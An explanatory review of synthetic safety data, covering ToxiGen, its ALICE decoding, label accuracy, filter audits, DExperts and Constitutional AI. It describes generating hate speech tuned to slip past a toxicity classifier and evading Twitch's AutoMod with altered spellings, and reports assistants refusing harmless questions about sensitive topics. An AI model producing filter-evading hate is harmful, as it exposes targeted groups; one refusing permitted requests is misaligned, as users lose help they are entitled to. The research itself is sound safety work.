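# Synthetic safety data for language models: ToxiGen, Constitutional AI and principle-driven methods compared

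## What synthetic safety data is and why developers began to generate it

Synthetic safety data is text that a language model has written or labelled and that developers use to train or test the safety of another model, or of a filter that screens a model's output. Examples include insulting sentences for training a filter and refusals for a chat assistant to imitate. The model that writes the data is called the generator. Synthetic data is older than language models. Johansson, Bright and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring responsible applications of Synthetic Data to advance Online Safety Research*, describe it as data that mimic the properties of a genuine dataset, and note that research on it is well advanced for survey tables. Convincing synthetic text came later, with models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020), and hate speech was one of the first safety problems on which researchers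 tried it.

### Training stages and filters

In pretraining, developers teach a language model to predict text by adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. The resulting model can continue almost any text in the same manner, including abusive text.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same procedure to a much smaller set of prompts with example answers that the developers want the model to reproduce. Training on preferences usually follows. Raters see two answers to one prompt and pick the better one, and developers use many such choices to train a preference model, which gives each answer a score. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the two scores, so equal scores give a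 probability of 50% and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. The assistant then writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the raters are human, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model compares the answers. A written set of principles, called a constitution, may guide the model's choices, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), where a model corrects and ranks its own answers.

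A filter is a classifier, a second and usually smaller model that scores a text. The system blocks or removes texts that score above a threshold the developer sets. A toxicity classifier scores how likely a text is to be hateful or abusive. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used such classifiers to filter both pretraining text and model output. Their strictest pretraining threshold left only 22% of the documents. To filter output, they had the model generate up to four continuations of a prompt, and the system returned the first with a very low toxicity score or, if none qualified, the lowest-scoring one. Without any filter, 87% of toxic prompts produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries, as scored by a different classifier. The output filter alone reduced that to 31%.

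Training a filter requires harmful and harmless texts with correct labels. Training an assistant requires prompts with good answers, or pairs of answers with a verdict on which is better. Testing either one requires inputs that it has not met in training and for which the right response is known. Most published safety data is for testing. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that 112 were only for evaluation, while six contained good conversations for training. Of the 102 datasets released since 2023, 21 were written entirely by language models, most often a version of GPT-3.5. The review does not cover unpublished data that companies generate for their own assistants.

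### The measures

The first five rows of the table use an example in which 100 of 1,000 posts are hateful and a classifier flags 120, 80 of them correctly.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | Harmless texts that the classifier flags | 40 posts |
| False negatives | Harmful texts that the classifier lets through | 20 posts |
| Precision | Share of flagged texts that are harmful | 80 of 120, or 67% |
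| Recall | Share of harmful texts that the classifier flags | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision P and recall R: 2PR/(P+R) | 0.73 |
| AUC (area under the curve) | Chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one, whatever the threshold; 0.5 is guessing | At 0.90, the harmful text scores higher in 90 of 100 pairs |
| Attack success rate | Share of hostile prompts that draw a harmful answer | 30 of 200, or 15% |
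| Over-refusal rate | Share of harmless requests that the assistant declines | 20 of 250, or 8% |
| Elo score | Rating computed from head-to-head comparisons; the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model wins | A lead of 100 points predicts 64% wins |

Precision and F1 depend heavily on how much of the test set is harmful. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020) give the extreme case in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*: if 70% of a dataset is hate speech, a system that flags everything has 70% precision and perfect recall. Precision falls when harmful posts are rarer. The classifier in the example wrongly flags 40 of 900 harmless posts and has 67% precision, but on a platform where one post in a hundred is hateful, the same classifier's precision would be about 15%.

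### What was wrong with scraped data

Abuse is rare on real platforms. Vidgen and Derczynski estimate that it probably makes up less than 1% of posts, depending on the community, yet it averaged 36.7% of the 63 training datasets they reviewed. The gap comes from how researchers collected posts. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) reports from earlier work that under 3% of tweets are hateful. At that rate, nearly all the money spent on labeling a random sample would go to tweets that aren't hateful. So researchers searched for posts containing words from a list of "hate words" and had people label only the matches, which left out hateful posts that used other words.

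These searches were most likely to miss implicit toxicity, which is hateful meaning expressed without slurs or swearwords. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021), in *Implicitly Abusive Language*, checked the abusive posts in eight English datasets against a lexicon of abusive words. In the two largest datasets, about three quarters of the abusive posts contained such a word. In five smaller or more specialised datasets, only 33% to 54% did, so much more of the abuse was implicit, but the sampling had left other clues that a post was abusive.

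Social Bias Frames, a dataset of about 45,000 posts, is the best-known example. In it, 93.8% of the posts that mention Jews are labeled abusive, as are 87.8% of those that mention Muslims, 87.2% for black people, 75.2% for gay people and 67.3% for women. A classifier can score well on a test set drawn from the same data by flagging the group's name and ignoring the rest of the sentence. Deleting the names does not help much, as Wiegand and colleagues point out, because a mention of Hitler or ISIS still reveals the group. Many posts also came from joke forums and took the form of a question with a short answer. More than 80% of the posts in that form were abusive, so a classifier could predict the label fairly well from the punctuation alone.

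These shortcuts also caused harm outside the datasets. Welbl and colleagues found that, after strong filtering, human readers judged most of the texts that still scored as highly toxic to be harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the flagged texts from their most strictly filtered model. That model also became worse at predicting text in general, especially text about women and ethnic minorities and tweets in African-American English. A filter's bias can therefore pass into an assistant that was never trained on the filter's data. *TOXIGEN* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) cites the link between group names and toxicity labels as a reason to generate training data for filters, with implicit hate speech and an equal number of harmless sentences about each group.

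Annotators also often disagreed about what counts as abuse, and only 16 of the 63 datasets that Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed came with detailed instructions for annotators. Participants in a workshop described in *Queering the Audits* (2026) complained that annotators who do not know queer culture mark drag performances and discussions of queer health as harmful, but not equivalent heterosexual content.

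### Cost and strain

Careful labelling was affordable only for small datasets. Rahman and colleagues paid about $5,000, or roughly 50 cents a tweet, to have three crowdworkers label each of 9,667 tweets. They had used existing classifiers to select tweets likely to be hateful, but still found only about 14% to be hateful, so each hateful example cost more than three dollars. At that rate, 100,000 hateful examples would cost several hundred thousand dollars.

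The harm to workers is harder to measure. *AURA* (2024), a study of people who label, moderate and test harmful content, cites research that likens the effects on moderators, including post-traumatic stress and burnout, to those on emergency dispatchers and sex-trafficking detectives. Workshop participants in *Queering the Audits* cited press reports of Kenyan annotators who earned under $2 an hour. The harm varies with working conditions. In DeepMind's *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), annotators reported a worse effect than from similar annotation work in only 12 of 533 well-being surveys, a smaller share than Welbl and colleagues had found. This surprised the researchers, who guessed that mixing harmful with harmless material and letting people skip tasks had helped, but they did not test this.

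A generator seemed to avoid all of these problems at once. It can write any number of examples in any proportion, and nobody has to read most of them. This is also a weakness, because the labels on the unread examples haven't been checked.

### An early attempt to enlarge hate speech data

Before ToxiGen, Wullach, Adler and Minkov generated a million short texts for *Towards Hate Speech Detection at Large via Deep Generative Modeling* (2020), half meant as hate speech and half as harmless. When they read a sample of 1,000, they judged 65% of the hate speech labels and 86% of the harmless labels to be correct.

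Their second study, *Fight Fire with Fire* (2021), used the same method with stronger classifiers. It started from five human-labelled datasets, four of tweets and one from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront. For each dataset, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on the hateful examples and another on the harmless ones. Each copy then generated texts of up to 30 tokens from an empty prompt. The researchers also trained BERT, a small language model well suited to classification, to recognise hate using the same labelled examples. They kept only the "hateful" outputs that BERT scored above 0.7, which discarded about two thirds of them. They then added between 10,000 and 240,000 synthetic texts, half hateful and half harmless, to the original data and trained BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, as classifiers on the mixture.

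Using 240,000 synthetic texts raised F1 on unseen posts from the same dataset by a relative average of 10% for BERT, 13% for RoBERTa and 3% for ALBERT. Nearly all of the gain came from recall. The researchers also compared synthetic text with human-labelled posts borrowed from the other four datasets. As few as 10,000 synthetic texts did better on average than the borrowed posts, which usually numbered about 80,000. This is a good result for the method, but the comparison favours it because the generator had learned from the same dataset that supplied the test posts.

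In a harder test, the classifiers were trained on four datasets and tested on the fifth. Average F1 rose by between 7% and 32%, depending on the classifier. These averages need some caution because the baseline scores reported for one of the five datasets are identical to those in the easier test, which looks like a copying error. F1 can also overstate an improvement. The largest single gain was ALBERT's on one set of tweets, where F1 rose from 0.29 to 0.62 as recall went from 18% to 93% and precision dropped from 76% to 47%. But 40% of that dataset is hateful, so a system that flagged every tweet would have scored 0.57.

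Wullach and colleagues thought their method helped mainly by widening vocabulary. The synthetic texts contained hateful words that were missing from the original data, such as "barbarians" and "deranged", and repeated the rarer ones often enough for a classifier to learn them. The researchers also thought existing models remained weak on sarcasm and implicit hate. The method eased the shortage of examples but left the harder problem of detecting hate without hateful words largely unsolved.

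### Blind spots

A blind spot is a kind of input on which a model fails, but which tests drawn from the same source as its training data do not reveal. A test score is an average over kinds of input, weighted by how often each appears in the test. If a generator never writes sarcastic hate, the classifier does not learn to detect it, and the failure does not affect the score because the test contains no sarcasm either. Suppose sarcasm makes up a tenth of real hate speech, and the classifier catches 95% of everything else but no sarcasm. Recall would be 95% on a test from the same generator, however large, but 85.5% on real posts.

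Testing a classifier on data from the same generator that produced its training data can leave both shortcuts and wrong labels undetected. If the generator mentions a group only in toxic sentences, a classifier that flags the group's name will pass any test made with that generator. If the generator systematically labels a harmless kind of sentence as hateful, the test will count the classifier as correct when it repeats the mistake.

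Human-written data also has blind spots. When Rahman and colleagues tested several recent detectors on their broader collection of tweets, performance fell drastically, which the detectors' own test sets had not shown. Wiegand and colleagues recommend such out-of-distribution tests, which use examples from a different source or situation than the training data, as standard practice. How different the source must be is a matter of judgement. Rahman and colleagues used classifiers trained on five older datasets to help choose which tweets to label, so their collection is unlikely to include hate that all of those classifiers missed. The cross-dataset test in *Fight Fire with Fire* has a similar weakness, because four of its five datasets consist of tweets, many of which researchers had found by searching for the same sorts of words.

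## ToxiGen, 2022: generating implicit hate speech to train filters

Hartvigsen and colleagues designed ToxiGen to cover hate speech that uses no hateful words, which the method of Wullach and colleagues had largely missed. The dataset has 274,186 English sentences about 13 minority groups, all written by GPT-3. About half are labeled "toxic" and half "benign", in nearly equal numbers for each group. In ToxiGen, 98.2% of the sentences contain nothing on a public list of profanities, compared with 71.5% of the posts in Social Bias Frames.

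### Prompts and demonstrations

GPT-3 tends to continue whatever pattern it is given. After five sentences of one sort, it usually adds a sixth of the same sort, so Hartvigsen and colleagues needed good lists of examples but did not have to fine-tune the model. They made 26 sets of example sentences, or demonstrations, with one toxic and one benign set for each of 13 groups: Black, Asian, Native American, Latino, Jewish, Muslim, Chinese, Mexican, Middle Eastern and LGBTQ+ people, women, people with mental disabilities, and people with physical disabilities.

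The benign demonstrations came from blogs and news articles, and the toxic ones came from hate forums and Reddit. Because suitable sentences were scarce, the researchers started with a few, passed them to GPT-3, read many of its responses and added the best to the set. They repeated this until each set had 20 to 50 sentences.

To produce a new sentence, a program draws five demonstrations at random from one set, puts each on its own line after a hyphen, and ends the prompt with a bare hyphen. GPT-3 writes the next list item and stops at the line break. The whole dataset grew from somewhere between 520 and 1,300 demonstrations, all picked by the researchers, so any kind of hate unlike those examples had little chance of appearing in the outputs.

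People did not read most of the 274,186 sentences in ToxiGen. Each sentence has a prompt label, which is taken from the prompt that produced it. If the five demonstrations in the prompt were toxic, the new sentence is labeled toxic, whatever GPT-3 wrote.

### ALICE: choosing words against a classifier

Prompting alone does not ensure that the sentences will be hard for existing filters to classify, so Hartvigsen and colleagues generated 14,174 of them, about 5% of the dataset, with their own decoding method, ALICE. Decoding turns a language model's probabilities into text. They generated the other 260,012 sentences with ordinary top-k decoding, which draws each token at random from the k most probable ones.

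ALICE is a form of beam search. The program keeps several unfinished sentences at once (ten in this case), tries out many next tokens for each, scores the results and keeps the best ten. Plain beam search scores a token by its log probability under the language model. ALICE adds a term from a toxicity classifier:

score = λ_L · log p_LM(next token | text so far) + λ_C · log p_CLF(text so far plus next token)

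Here p_LM is the probability that GPT-3 gives to the token. p_CLF is the probability that the classifier gives to the label the researchers want, "benign" or "toxic", once the token is added. The weights λ_L and λ_C control how much each term counts, and Hartvigsen and colleagues set both to 0.5. Their classifier was HateBERT, a version of BERT retrained to detect abusive language.

Suppose the prompt is toxic and the target label is "benign". GPT-3 gives token A a probability of 0.30, and HateBERT gives the sentence with A a 0.2 probability of being benign. For token B, these probabilities are 0.10 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, A scores 0.5 × ln 0.30 + 0.5 × ln 0.2, or about −1.41. B scores 0.5 × ln 0.10 + 0.5 × ln 0.9, or about −1.20, so it ranks higher even though GPT-3 gave it a lower probability.

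The researchers used ALICE in two ways. To try to generate hate speech that a filter lets through (false negatives), they used toxic prompts and rewarded tokens that made HateBERT more confident that the text was benign. To try to generate harmless sentences that a filter blocks (false positives), they used benign prompts and rewarded tokens that raised HateBERT's probability of "toxic".

In the false-negative setting, HateBERT's confidence in "benign" can rise either because the hate has become subtler or because it has disappeared. The formula rewards both equally, and the sentence is labeled "toxic" in either case because the label comes from the prompt. Hartvigsen and colleagues knew this, and they even recommend the same setting to detoxify a model's output. When the setting is used to make training data, someone has to read the sentences to find out whether they are still hateful.

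### What readers made of the sentences

Hartvigsen and colleagues set aside a test set of 792 sentences, none close in wording to a training sentence, and paid three crowdworkers to read each one. For 90.5% of the sentences, most of the readers thought a person had written them. This shows that the text was fluent, but not that its labels were right.

The readers also rated how harmful each sentence was on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers counted ratings above 3 as toxic, 3 as ambiguous and lower ratings as non-toxic. All three readers chose the same class for 55% of the sentences. Fleiss' kappa was 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is moderate agreement, at least as good as in earlier hate speech datasets. Of the test sentences, 30.2% were toxic. If about half of the test sentences came from toxic prompts, as in the full dataset, at most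 about 60% of the sentences from those prompts were toxic.

The much higher figure in the abstract, 94.5%, is the share of toxic examples that annotators labelled as hate speech. It covers only sentences that readers had already rated as toxic, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the prompt labels. An appendix gives that accuracy, based on 8,960 randomly chosen training sentences checked by workers from the same pool.

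| Result of the check | Ordinary decoding | ALICE |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from toxic prompts that readers rated toxic | 57.9% | 66.9% |
| Sentences from benign prompts that readers rated non-toxic | 90.0% | 93.2% |
| Toxic sentences that fooled HateBERT | 26.9% | 59.0% |
| Non-toxic sentences that fooled HateBERT | 11.4% | 15.5% |

ToxiGen has 136,781 sentences with a toxic prompt label. At these rates, and if ALICE wrote about 5% of them, about 57,000 are sentences that readers would not rate as toxic. About 13,500 of the 137,405 "benign" sentences would also fail the check, which brings the total to roughly a quarter of all the prompt labels. Some of these sentences are ambiguous rather than mislabelled, and the readers made mistakes too. They passed one sentence that praises a misogynist online movement, probably because they did not recognise its acronym. Still, the documentation's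 description of the prompt labels as "slightly noisy, though largely accurate" seems generous.

The errors are also lopsided, with about four sentences wrongly labelled "toxic" for each one wrongly labelled "benign". They blur the line between hateful and harmless remarks about a group, and push a classifier towards flagging more of the harmless ones. They will not teach it to flag a group's name, because the name is about equally common under both labels. The label for the intended group also comes from the prompt, and it is no more reliable. At least one reader found a reference to exactly that group in 78.3% of the ALICE sentences and 70.4% of the others.

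It is less clear which decoder produces better labels. In a smaller study, the researchers used each decoder to generate one sentence from each of 125 prompts. Readers rated as toxic 42 of the 62 sentences that ordinary decoding produced from toxic prompts (67.7%), but only 25 of the 62 from ALICE (40.3%). The large check found the opposite order, and the gap between ALICE's 67% there and 40% here is too wide to be chance. Hartvigsen and colleagues do not explain the difference. The small study compares the decoders more fairly because it gave both the same prompts, and its result would be expected if ALICE often removes the hate instead of disguising it. The large check is the better guide to the released dataset because it sampled that dataset directly.

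### What the classifiers learned

The researchers then trained two existing classifiers, HateBERT and the RoBERTa-based ToxDectRoBERTa, on ToxiGen, treating the prompt labels as correct. They tested both on three human-written datasets: Social Bias Frames; the Implicit Hate Corpus, which consists of tweets; and DynaHate, which contains sentences people wrote to fool a classifier. The table shows the AUC before and after training on an equal mixture of ALICE and ordinary text. Because ALICE text was scarce, the mixture could have contained at most about 28,000 sentences, a tenth of the dataset.

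| Test data | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | ToxDectRoBERTa before | ToxDectRoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ToxiGen's own test set | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The first three rows are an out-of-distribution test, and both classifiers improved on all three. This is the best evidence in favour of ToxiGen, because it shows that generated sentences helped classifiers recognise hate that people had written, even with a quarter of the labels in doubt. But HateBERT's score on DynaHate before this training was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, and at 0.66 afterwards it still ranks a harmless text above a hateful one in about a third of pairs. Hartvigsen and colleagues also did not train the classifiers on a similar amount of human-written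 text, so it's hard to say how much of the gain was due to ToxiGen and how much any further training on the subject would have given.

On ToxiGen's own test set, HateBERT's score rose from 0.57 to 0.96. A developer who ran only this test would conclude that the problem of implicit hate was nearly solved.

This is probably partly because the classifiers learned the generator's style. The researchers also trained HateBERT on text from one decoder at a time. Trained only on ALICE text, it scored 1.00 on the ALICE sentences in the test set and 0.80 on the others. Trained only on text from ordinary decoding, it scored 0.95 on ordinary sentences and 0.80 on ALICE ones. GPT-3 wrote all of this text from the same demonstrations about the same groups, and only the decoding differed. If the classifier had learned only to recognise hateful meaning, such a small change should not have lowered its score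 by 15 to 20 points.

HateBERT's perfect score is odd, given that three people agreed fully on only 55% of the test set. The classifier may have benefited from how ALICE generated the text. ALICE had pushed sentences from toxic prompts towards HateBERT's "benign" label and sentences from benign prompts towards "toxic", so HateBERT could do well on ALICE text just by learning to reverse its earlier classifications. Before training, its AUC on those sentences was 0.44, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. ToxDectRoBERTa, which was not used in the decoding, reached 0.92 on ALICE text after the same training.

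The choice of demonstrations may have left another clue to the labels throughout the dataset. The benign examples came from news articles and blogs and the toxic ones from forums, so GPT-3's imitations could differ in tone as well as content. A classifier that had learned to tell journalism from forum talk would do well on ToxiGen and badly on politely worded bigotry. Results on the three human-written test sets show that the classifiers learned more than this, but the experiments do not separate the effect of tone from that of content.

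### New labels in TRuST

Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) relabelled ToxiGen's sentences for *Something Just Like TRuST*, which merges them with four smaller datasets of human-written posts. They found ToxiGen's original labels "particularly noisy", which they attribute to the assumption that a toxic prompt always yields a toxic sentence. Six students labelled 11,498 examples from the merged data, and a RoBERTa classifier trained on most of these labelled the remaining 288,000. In the final dataset, 38% of the examples are labelled toxic.

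The new labels at least depend on each sentence's content. But the classifier still assigned most of them, and it agreed with the students on only 79% of 982 test examples. The students also followed a stricter rule for calling a sentence toxic than ToxiGen's readers did. They were to label a sentence non-toxic if it had an easily available harmless interpretation, and a lot of implicit hate has one. The same sentence could therefore be labeled toxic in one dataset and non-toxic in the other even if nobody made a mistake.

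Atil and colleagues also found that models were about 20% more accurate on GPT-3's sentences than on human-written ones. Generated hate speech seems to be easier to classify, so a test with a large share of it will make a filter look better than it is.

### An audit of Twitch

*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) used ToxiGen to audit AutoMod, a machine-learning tool that the live-streaming platform Twitch offers streamers to hold back abusive chat messages. As far as anyone outside the company knows, AutoMod had not been trained on ToxiGen. The researchers opened channels that no other user could see, set AutoMod's hate filters to their strictest level, and ran chatbots that posted more than 107,000 comments from four datasets.

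To reduce the label problem, they used only 40,000 ToxiGen sentences, which they chose with a classifier released with the dataset. Half were generated from toxic prompts and the classifier scored them at 0.8 or higher. The other half were generated from benign prompts and it scored them at 0.2 or lower. This removes many wrong labels, but it also removes the borderline sentences, so the remaining ones should have been easier to judge than ToxiGen as a whole.

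AutoMod caught 7% of the hateful ToxiGen sentences. It caught 6% of the hateful tweets in the Implicit Hate Corpus, 19% of the hateful posts in Social Bias Frames, 41% in DynaHate and 22% overall. The close match between ToxiGen and the Implicit Hate Corpus is reassuring because people wrote the tweets, so in this case AutoMod's weakness on synthetic text also exists on real text.

Further experiments showed that AutoMod was responding largely to particular words. Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive posts without slurs that AutoMod had let through, and replaced the neutral name of each group with a slur. AutoMod then blocked all 110. They also had GPT-4o write harmless educational or empowering sentences using 20 sensitive expressions. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest, although Twitch's guidelines allow such uses. Small changes to offensive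 expressions, such as added spaces or altered spelling, could get them past AutoMod, and some of these changes reduced the share it caught from 100% to 4%.

These results suggest that the filter relies on particular words, a fault that ToxiGen was designed to correct three years earlier. The test of harmless sentences was small and also synthetic, so its exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

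### A detoxification method under test

Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, used ToxiGen's prompts for a different purpose, to test whether a method that makes a language model's output less toxic also works against implicit hate. They replicated DExperts, which adjusts the probability of each token as ALICE does, but always in the direction of harmless text. It combines the base model with an "expert" trained on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones:

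log P = log P_base + α · (log P_expert − log P_anti-expert)

The program then rescales the results so that they add up to one. With α at 1.5, the value in the replication, the program multiplies a token's weight by 2^1.5, or about 2.8, if the expert assigns the token twice the probability that the anti-expert does.

The base model was GPT-2 Small. On sentence openings from ordinary web pages, 4.2% of its continuations were toxic without DExperts, and none were toxic with it. On ToxiGen prompts, 1.5% of its continuations were toxic with DExperts. Surana and colleagues interpret the difference as a gap in robustness between explicit and implicit toxicity.

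The experiment doesn't fully support that claim. The researchers did not run GPT-2 on ToxiGen prompts without DExperts, so it is unclear how many toxic continuations the method prevented. They measured toxicity with Perspective API, Google's scoring service, which they concede may miss implicit hate. Atil and colleagues found that Perspective was 50% accurate on TRuST's test set, 40% of which comes from ToxiGen. The true rate of toxic continuations could therefore be well above 1.5%.

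DExperts took 3.2 seconds per continuation on ToxiGen prompts and 2.0 seconds on the web prompts. The researchers had raised the maximum length from 20 tokens to 30 for the ToxiGen prompts, and generating 50% more tokens would account for most of the extra time. They instead attribute it to the ToxiGen prompts being harder for the model to process. The slowdown from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds on the web prompts is better evidence of how much time DExperts adds.

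### A benchmark for chat models

ToxiGen has also become a safety test for chat models. Developers give a model ToxiGen prompts and report how often a classifier labels its continuations toxic. They usually use a RoBERTa classifier that Hartvigsen and colleagues released with the dataset. It was trained on the 8,960 human-checked sentences, so it does not simply reproduce the prompt labels.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models of that name, used this procedure. For the largest model, the share of toxic continuations fell from 24.60% before safety training to 0.01% after it. All four sizes scored between 0.00% and 0.02%, and ChatGPT scored 0.20%. When every well-trained model scores close to zero, the test can no longer show which one is safer. Meta's human raters found violations in about 4% of the 34-billion-parameter model's answers to about 2,000 hostile prompts, though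 that model had scored 0.02% on ToxiGen. Those prompts covered many dangers besides hate, so the two numbers measure different things, but a low ToxiGen score is little help in predicting the broader violation rate.

A low score can also mean that a model refuses too readily, since a model that declines every prompt about a minority group gets a perfect score on this test. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) compared models fine-tuned on different public collections of instructions. Training the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA model on one such collection cut its toxic continuations from 82.6% to 5.2%. Larger models trained on answers from OpenAI's models produced almost no toxic continuations, fewer than OpenAI's models themselves. The researchers suspect that their models had learned to refuse too often.

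The classifier that serves as judge adds uncertainty. *ROBBIE* (2023), a comparison of bias tests for language models, cites an AUC of 93% for it, based on ToxiGen's own validation data. The paper also notes that the classifier beats HateBERT on three human-written datasets, so it's a reasonable tool. But the prompts and the judge come from the same source, so they can share blind spots.

*Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2024) collected prompts from real conversations and compared them with a sample from ToxiGen, scoring the models' answers with Perspective API. The smallest Llama 2 chat model had an average toxicity score of 23.0 on the real prompts and 11.8 on ToxiGen's. Most of the difference was in profanity (15.8 against 2.1) and insults (12.6 against 4.7). For attacks on identity, which are ToxiGen's subject, the score was slightly higher on ToxiGen's prompts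 (8.7) than on the real ones (8.0). ToxiGen's prompts therefore do test the one kind of toxicity they were written for, but the benchmark's users have often reported the result as toxicity in general.

Hosseini, Palangi and Awadallah (2023) tried to clean the data before using it in *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms*. Of the roughly 10,000 sentences that people had checked, they kept the 6,541 on whose target group all annotators agreed. *ROBBIE* uses this revised set. They then tested whether 24 older language models assign lower probability to harmful sentences than to benign ones. They divided each sentence's perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the sentence a lower probability, by its harm rating. The safety score is the share of harmful–benign pairs in which the harmful sentence has the higher result. An ideal model would score 1, but all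 24 scored below 0.5 for every group.

That sounds worse than it is, because the score depends largely on dividing perplexity by the harm rating. The GPT-2 models assigned harmful sentences slightly lower probability than benign ones, with typical perplexities of about 39 and 32. Dividing by a harm rating of 4 for the harmful sentence and 1 for the benign one gives about 10 and 32. To score well, a model would need perplexities several times higher on harmful sentences than on benign ones.

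ToxiGen remains in use. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024) describes a software library that includes the ToxiGen classifier as a toxicity detector. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025), the report on a new language model, uses both the prompts and the classifier. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) tests whether a model can detect toxicity in 10,000 ToxiGen sentences, treating their toxic or non-toxic labels as the correct answers. If those labels come from the prompts, a detector that agreed with human readers on every sentence would score only about 74%, and a detector could score higher only by repeating some of the dataset's errors.

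### Groups, language and readers

Hartvigsen and colleagues chose the 13 groups because they considered them frequent targets of prejudice from a US perspective. They deliberately left out historically dominant groups, such as white or heterosexual people. ToxiGen has no prompt set for Roma, Dalits or refugees, or for people who belong to two of the groups at once, such as Muslim women. TRuST's categories are wider and include refugees, white people, men and politicians.

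All the sentences are in English and have no speaker or surrounding conversation. Hosseini and colleagues argue that the set is still suitable for English-language models in general, since GPT-3 was trained on English text from around the world. That range of training text may help with vocabulary and phrasing, but it does not add any groups to the set, and the demonstrations still determined what GPT-3 wrote about.

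The 51 crowdworkers whose judgements exposed the faulty labels were a narrow sample. In an optional survey, 57% of them identified as white, 10% as Black, 4% as Asian, 4% as Hispanic and 6% as LGBTQ+. If they shared the work equally, only about one sentence in nine had an Asian annotator among its three, even among sentences about Asian people.

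## Constitutional AI, 2022: a model corrects and ranks its own answers

ToxiGen's labels came from the prompts, regardless of what GPT-3 wrote. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model reads each answer before correcting or ranking it according to a written principle. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used this method to train an assistant without human labels for harmfulness.

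Anthropic's researchers wanted to fix their earlier assistant's habit of refusing to discuss sensitive topics. They had trained it by RLHF on human judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness. When a user asked for the best career path for a woman, it replied that it was unable to respond. After one objectionable question, it could keep giving such replies for the rest of the conversation. The researchers blamed their data, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts. Fixing this with RLHF would have required buying tens of thousands of new human judgements, whereas they could rewrite a principle in a few minutes.

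### First stage: criticism and revision

The process begins with a helpful-only model, which tends to go along with harmful requests because Anthropic had trained it by RLHF on helpfulness alone. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app it has made up, VeryEasyHack.

A program then adds an instruction to the conversation for the model to identify how its last answer was harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. The program adds a second instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. In the new answer, the model strongly advises against the idea and mentions the legal risk. The program keeps only the user's request and this revised answer, so a model trained on such pairs learns to give the corrected answer straight away.

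Each principle in this stage contains one instruction to criticize the answer and one to revise it. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 of them. Many overlap and cover harm in general, while others deal with misogyny, crime or content unsuitable for children. The model revised its answer to each prompt four times, each time using a randomly drawn principle. It sometimes wrote a revision where a criticism belonged, or the reverse, so the researchers added worked examples to the prompt.

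Drawing principles at random can produce odd revisions. In one sample, the user asks how to steal from a grocery store. In the first revision, the model calls theft unethical and illegal and suggests food banks, and in the third it adds a plea not to commit a crime. In the fourth criticism, apparently prompted by the principle about children, the model says that discussing illegality may be too intense for them. The last revision doesn't mention the law, although nothing suggested that a child was asking.

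The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four steps, so a questionable final revision was only one of four the model learned from for each prompt. The 182,831 prompts yielded about 731,000 revisions. The researchers mixed in about 271,000 ordinary answers from the helpful-only model to keep the new model useful.

### Second stage: ranking pairs of answers

The fine-tuned model now writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A second model, the feedback model, receives the conversation, the two answers marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 further principles. One is to choose the answer that sounds more like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi. Another is to choose the less harmful answer while avoiding preachy ones. The feedback model is usually a pretrained model not trained as an assistant. Its input ends with "The answer is:", and the program reads the probabilities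 that the feedback model assigns to (A) and (B) as the continuation.

Suppose the log-probabilities are −0.9 for A and −1.6 for B. The probabilities are then e^−0.9, or about 0.41, and e^−1.6, or about 0.20. The remaining probability goes to other continuations, so the program divides both numbers by their sum, 0.61, and gets 0.67 and 0.33. These two values form a soft label, whereas a hard label would be 1 for A and 0 for B, recording only that A scored higher.

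The choice of label affects how far apart the preference model learns to score the two answers. Under the usual formula for preference models, a lead of 0.7 points for A corresponds to a probability of 0.67 that A is better, so training on a soft label of 0.67 pushes the scores that far apart and no further. A hard label sets the target probability to 1, which no finite lead can reach, so training keeps pushing the scores apart even when the feedback model gave the two answers nearly equal probabilities. Soft labels worked much better. Bai and colleagues think this is because the feedback model's probabilities are fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers given a 67% probability of being better are better about 67% of the time.

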